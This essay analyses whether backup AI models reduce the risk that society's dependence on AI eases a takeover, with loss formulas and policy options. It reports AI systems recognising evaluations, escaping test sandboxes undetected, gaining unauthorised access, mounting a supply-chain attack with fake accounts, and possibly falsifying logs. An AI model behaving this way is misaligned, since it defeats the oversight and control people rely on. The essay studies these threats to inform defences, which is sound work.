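Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, argues that companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. A good open model also makes attacks cheaper. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the proprietary models it rivalled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with leading cyber skills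 would probably speed up attacks significantly. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell competing products, but SaferAI is a non-profit and makes much the same argument.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replies that all defenders, not just a chosen few, need powerful models without restrictions. His company had to use GLM-5.2 when proprietary models refused to help. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues in TechRadar that rules restricting honest defenders put them at a disadvantage if attackers can get capable models anyway. An article in Lawfare argues that the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors is unwinnable and that governments should concentrate on stronger defences.

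Existing models may also be less dangerous than the warnings suggest. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not manage the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, managed it on an average of 20 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). This offers little reassurance about later models, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the same benchmark within two months.

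The replies are strongest against bans on use. If the United States forbade its hospitals to run Kimi, criminals would keep their copies and the hospitals would lose their fallback. A limit on new releases would affect attackers too, because they couldn't download a model that nobody had published. Lambert thinks such limits are impossible to enforce, since another country could train a model close to the leading ones and release it. He may be too confident, because almost all the leading open models come from two countries, which set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. If both agreed to stop releases, anyone else could take years to catch up.

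For models with ordinary abilities, the benefit to hospitals and small companies seems to outweigh the added risk. Papadatos has the stronger argument when a model can break into well-defended networks by itself, at least until defenders have had time to use the model first.

### Vetted access and public funding

Some developers give approved security teams fuller access to a model without publishing its weights. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the break-in. This solves the problem of refusals, but a hospital that lost OpenAI's service would also lose its vetted access. Vetted access would work as a fallback only if approved organisations received the weights, and each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

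A publicly funded model would depend less on a company's business plans. A public consortium in Switzerland has trained and published one, Apertus, though it does not compete with the leading models. In February, Lambert predicted that governments would turn to open models as the only realistic way to start building their own AI.

The cost could be affordable if many institutions shared it. Suppose a strong new model costs $300 million, which is within the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues give for a leading system. If the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic's records software split the cost of one new model a year, each would pay about $108,000 annually, slightly less than the idle standby priced earlier. Research and failed training runs would add to this, and the hospitals would still need servers.

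A publicly funded open-weight model could be a year behind the leading models and still draft notes, answer routine enquiries and help maintain software. Governments could also choose not to train it specifically to find security flaws. This would reduce the danger of misuse but make the model less suitable for defending networks, so security teams would still need a stronger one from a commercial developer. Public funding can also be cut, just as a company can change its strategy.

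## Whether a fallback weakens the argument from dependence

A society with working substitutes can switch off an AI system it distrusts without losing essential functions. This weakens the argument that dependence on AI makes a takeover easier, but doesn't refute it. A fallback helps most when people distrust one particular system, or the company behind it, and discover the problem in time. It does little if people lose influence slowly or come to distrust AI in general.

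### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four steps:

1. Organisations hand essential work to AI and gradually lose the staff and skills to do it any other way.
2. Switching the AI off would then cause serious harm within days or weeks.
3. People therefore keep a system running even when they distrust it, because the harm from switching it off is certain and the danger from keeping it is not.
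4. A system that people won't switch off needs less power to prevail, and so does anyone who controls it. It doesn't have to defeat an army as long as it stays useful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the best-known account of how the first step could come about. In it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government that lives on taxes has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content, while one that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less and have less reason to look after them. Since wealth buys political influence and politics shapes the economy, people's loss of influence in one would spread to the other.

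Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions that stop needing people, while the argument from dependence is about people who can't do without AI. Both happen when a machine takes over a job. But the paper presents its scenario as an alternative to a sudden takeover and says little about whether one would make the other easier, so the fourth step needs separate support.

The case for the fourth step rests on bargaining power. The owner of an AI system that people could easily switch off has to hide any abuse or be ready to fight. If switching it off would close the hospitals, the owner can make demands openly. A misaligned system would be in the same position, and each concession it won could make it harder to shut down later.

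People do sometimes accept very large losses to remove a danger, as when many governments closed much of their economies for weeks in 2020 to slow a pandemic. For now, AI systems also depend on people to make chips, replace broken machines and keep the electricity on. So the third step isn't inevitable, but these points are less reassuring when the evidence of danger is ambiguous, as it could easily be with an AI system that still does most of its work well.

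### How much freedom a substitute restores

The reply to the argument is aimed at the second step, which assumes that nothing can take the AI system's place. Suppose losing AI costs L a day, and a fallback restores a fraction f of what was lost after T days. Over H days, the loss is:

loss = L[T + (1 − f)(H − T)]

For the first T days people bear the full loss, and for the remaining H − T days they bear only the part the fallback can't make up. With H = 90, T = 14 and f = 0.8, the total loss is (14 + 0.2 × 76)L, or about 29L. Without a fallback it would be 90L. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative, not measured.

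| Situation | T (days) | f | Loss over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | 0 | 90L |
| Substitute tested and ready | 1 | 0.8 | 19L |
| The example above | 14 | 0.8 | 29L |
| Preparation starts after the failure | 42 | 0.8 | 52L |
| A much weaker substitute | 14 | 0.5 | 52L |
| Too few chips for everyone to switch | 14 | 0.3 | 67L |

In the example, starting one day sooner saves 0.8L, about as much as raising f by one percentage point. An organisation that already has a reasonable open model will therefore usually gain more from practising the switch than from waiting for a slightly better one.

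The formula is too simple because it assigns the same harm to every day without the system. A backlog of unchecked prescriptions gets more dangerous as it grows, and a hospital that turns patients away adds to the load on nearby hospitals. But staff may get better at working without the system after the first week.

A fallback also lowers the amount of evidence a government needs before switching off an AI system it distrusts. Suppose the system will cause harm D with probability p if it stays on, and switching it off would prevent that harm. Switching it off is worthwhile when p × D is greater than the resulting loss. If D is 300L, a government without a fallback should wait until it is 30% sure of the danger, while one with the example's fallback can act at about 10%. Early evidence of misalignment is likely to be weak, so this lower threshold could be the most valuable benefit of a fallback.

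The same calculation applies to blackmail. An owner who threatens to withdraw an AI system for 90 days can demand concessions worth up to 90L from a society with no substitute, but only up to 29L from one with the fallback in the example. The fallback removes about two thirds of the owner's leverage without anyone having to take the system away.

### When distrust comes too late

A fallback is useful only once somebody decides to use it, and a misaligned system might behave well while people are watching. AI models have become good at recognising when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

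A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's internal workings and had an AI judge score each transcript. In 43% of them, the judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the model's good results.

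Monitoring during real use is the other main way to catch a problem, and it is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra can now solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for six-minute problems.

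In another of these tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. The testers had also switched off its safeguards and let the monitor see only the model's actions, not its reasoning. Even so, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that took the most complex steps.

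Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight unnoticed, but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review, though it removed nothing. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, that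 conclusion becomes less secure with each more capable model.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do, since those in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

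Evidence, however, helps only if someone examines it. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test. Anthropic found out only in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), although it had the records all along and the model had apparently not hidden anything. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

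Customers may learn of a problem even later than the developer does, and a hospital can't stop using a model over an incident it hasn't heard about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but that the company disclosed the problem only at the end of July. The public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied.

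The loss formula counts only losses after people switch the system off. Suppose a flawed system causes harm worth 0.3L a day for 210 days before the shutoff, about as long as Anthropic took to find its January incident. That adds 63L, bringing the total to 153L without a fallback and 92L with one, so the fallback prevents 40% of the damage instead of 68%.

A hospital can shorten the delay by using its fallback to check the main system's work while the main system is running. Suppose the main system writes 6,000 notes a day, one in every thousand contains a harmful error, and an open model redoes 100 notes a day, chosen at random. The sample will include a bad note about once every ten days. If the comparison reveals half of these errors, staff will catch the first after 20 days on average, when the main system has written about 120 bad notes. Over 210 days it would have written 1,260. The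 comparison works less well if the two models make the same mistakes. It also wouldn't catch a system that behaved perfectly until it had one very good opportunity to do harm.

### When there is no moment to switch

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may never be an incident. A hospital starts by having AI draft its notes, then lets it check prescriptions, plan shifts and decide which patients to see first. Each change saves money and may well improve care. After ten years, few staff could run the hospital without AI, but nobody can say when it should have stopped.

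Kulveit and colleagues also describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and companies stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. A student who expects software to do a pharmacist's job has little reason to spend years training for it. Skills could therefore become scarce before the software is good enough to replace them.

An open model is a poor answer to this problem because it displaces the same workers. If a hospital replaces Claude with Kimi on its own servers, it gains control of the model but still lacks the pharmacists that AI replaced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. A hospital's model could follow the managers' instructions exactly while patients and staff had less and less say in those instructions.

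A fallback might even speed up the process by making it feel safer to rely on AI. In the example, the fallback cuts the loss from 90L to 29L. But if managers feel so secure that they dismiss most of the staff who could do the work by hand, L will rise. Once L has roughly tripled, the hospital is as exposed as it was without a fallback, and it has fewer people to turn to if the fallback fails.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of the gradual scenario for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Accidents could interrupt this progress and give people a reason to reconsider. After an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, the company announced on 18 August that it would slow its development of new models, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports. The slowdown didn't return any work to people, but it shows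 that visible harm can change a company's plans quickly.

The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* is more pessimistic, and argues that models of gradual disempowerment wrongly assume a healthy starting point, when public reasoning and institutions are already too weak to correct mistakes. If so, dependence on AI would take hold faster and be harder to reverse. The post presents this as a claim for discussion, not a finding, and the response to a serious incident would test it better than further argument.

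Organisations can create their own moment of decision. In the earlier example, five pharmacists could check 1,200 of the hospital's 6,000 daily notes by hand. The hospital could adopt a rule that it will stop cutting pharmacists' jobs if a yearly drill shows that staff can check fewer than 1,200. This would protect human skills directly, which a spare model can't do. Managers could still change the rule when it became expensive, but they would have to do so openly.

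### Attacks on the fallback

If a hostile AI system benefits from people's dependence on it, it has a reason to disable the substitutes. It could tamper with the weights, corrupt the software that runs them, break into the servers or buy up the spare computing capacity. In 2026, AI agents attacked organisations much like those that a fallback relies on, though apparently not to disable substitutes.

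Hugging Face hosts many of the open models that a hospital would download. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites independent investigators' estimate that about 700 agents attacked the company. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the whole incident. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, but agents that wanted to sabotage open models would also have had good reason to break into the company.

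The software that runs open models is another target. AISI (2026) describes an incident from July in which Mythos 5, during a security test, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which harms users through software they already trust. The attempt did no real damage. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Open models run on software such as vLLM, which accepts code from outside contributors, so a successful attack on it could reach thousands of organisations.

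The best protection is a complete working copy, including the model, the serving software and the instructions, kept on machines with no outside connection. Ideally the copy predates the suspect system. Old software lacks recent security fixes, but this matters less on a machine that attackers can't reach. The hospital also needs to protect its logs. Rein argues that if people treat an AI system as a possible adversary, they should treat the records of its behaviour as security-critical, since a capable agent could falsify them.

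Keeping many separate copies of a model helps only if their weaknesses differ. Suppose each of the 2,784 American hospitals on Epic's records software has its own fallback, and an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one of them. If the attempts are independent, about 278 hospitals would still have a working model. But if all the hospitals install the same corrupted update, one successful attack could disable every copy.

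Fallbacks make a takeover harder even if an attacker could defeat many of them. According to the fourth step of the argument, a system that people can't switch off needs little power of its own. With substitutes in place, the system would have to break into thousands of machines, some of them disconnected, before anyone raised the alarm. Such an attack would probably be much easier to notice than quiet misbehaviour by one trusted supplier, and it could settle any doubt about whether to switch the system off.

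### The cost of staying prepared

Competition pushes organisations to rely on AI and discourages them from preparing to do without it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that political parties that use AI effectively will win elections, and that other parties will therefore have to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about companies and countries. A company that spends nothing on a fallback can charge less than its competitors, and it will look better run until something goes wrong.

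An organisation with a fallback can still use the best proprietary model every day, which answers the part of the objection about having to accept worse work. The only added cost is the standby system, about $120,000 a year for the hospital in the earlier examples if the system is prepared but idle.

Even that may be hard to justify to the hospital's finance director. A prepared hospital that switches in one day loses 19L over 90 days. An unprepared one that gets an open model running after four weeks loses 40L, so preparation saves roughly 22L. If L covers only the doctors' time lost on notes, it is $16,000 to $30,000 a day at an assumed $150 an hour. The standby then saves about $350,000 to $650,000 per 90-day loss of the supplier, and pays for itself only if such a loss happens every three to five years. It is much better value if the AI also does work that patients' safety depends on.

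The hospital also can't charge for most of the benefit to society. If thousands of organisations can manage without a supplier, a government can shut that supplier down without unacceptable disruption, which makes even hospitals with no fallback safer. Each hospital may therefore leave the expense to others. The usual remedy is a rule that applies to every competitor. The European Union already requires banks to have exit plans, so no bank there gains an advantage by going without one.

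Human skills are much more expensive to keep than a spare model. Pharmacists would need 200 hours a day to check every note by hand, which would cost $16,000 a day at an assumed $80 an hour. A week of that work costs about as much as a year of the idle standby. Competition is therefore likely to lead organisations to keep spare models but few people who could do the work without one.

The problem is harder for governments in military and intelligence work, where f depends on what a rival is using. A fallback that restores 80% of the work on clinical notes might restore far less of a country's ability to defend its networks, and leaders might reasonably decide that switching is too dangerous.

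### Dependence on AI as such

Changing suppliers doesn't affect the first step of the argument. A hospital that moves from Claude to a model on its own servers still can't do its work without AI, and it still needs accelerators, electricity and engineers who understand the system.

A local fallback does affect who can exploit the dependence, since no company can alter or withdraw thousands of separate copies on other people's machines. A company's owner who tried to seize power by controlling its AI would have much less leverage if customers could leave within a day.

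Separate copies of a model give less protection against misalignment, because they are likely to behave in the same way. If every hospital fell back on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the country would still depend on a single model, even though no single party controlled all the copies. Spreading hospitals across several models would reduce this risk, as long as the models didn't have the same flaws.

The reply fails completely if people have reason to distrust all advanced AI. Researchers might discover, for example, that a training method used by every leading developer tends to produce systems that deceive people. An open model trained with the same method would also be suspect. For any work that needs a trustworthy model, f would then fall to zero, and the loss over 90 days would return to 90L. Only older software, simpler models and people could reduce that loss.

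People may also need AI's help to decide whether to trust AI. MINT Research reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. This may have been ordinary unreliability, but an investigation of OpenAI's models would be easier to trust if it didn't depend on one of them. A second model from another developer would be a useful check, but it couldn't have replaced missing records, since the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

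### Which threats a fallback answers

Dependence is only one possible route to a takeover. An AI system that could cripple power grids or help someone make a biological weapon might coerce a society even if every hospital had a backup model. Substitutes could keep some services running during such an attack, but they wouldn't remove the threat. The table covers this case and those that involve dependence.

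| Threat | What a fallback changes | How well it answers the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or government withdraws a system, or threatens to | Reduces the loss that gives the threat its force | Well, if the substitute is ready and has enough capacity |
| An owner makes a model favour the owner's interests | Lets customers leave | Well, once someone notices |
| A misaligned model misbehaves and leaves evidence | Lets people act on a weaker suspicion | Fairly well, if the substitute doesn't share the fault |
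| A hostile system attacks the substitutes too | Forces it to reach many separate machines | Partly; offline copies matter most |
| A rival keeps the better system | Restores some ability to compete | Partly, and least in military and security work |
| A misaligned model behaves well until it can win openly | Gives people no earlier warning unless a comparison happens to reveal something | Poorly |
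| People gradually lose skills and influence | Changes who controls the AI, not how much work it does | Barely, and it may encourage more reliance |
| A system coerces people with weapons or sabotage | Keeps some services running | Barely |
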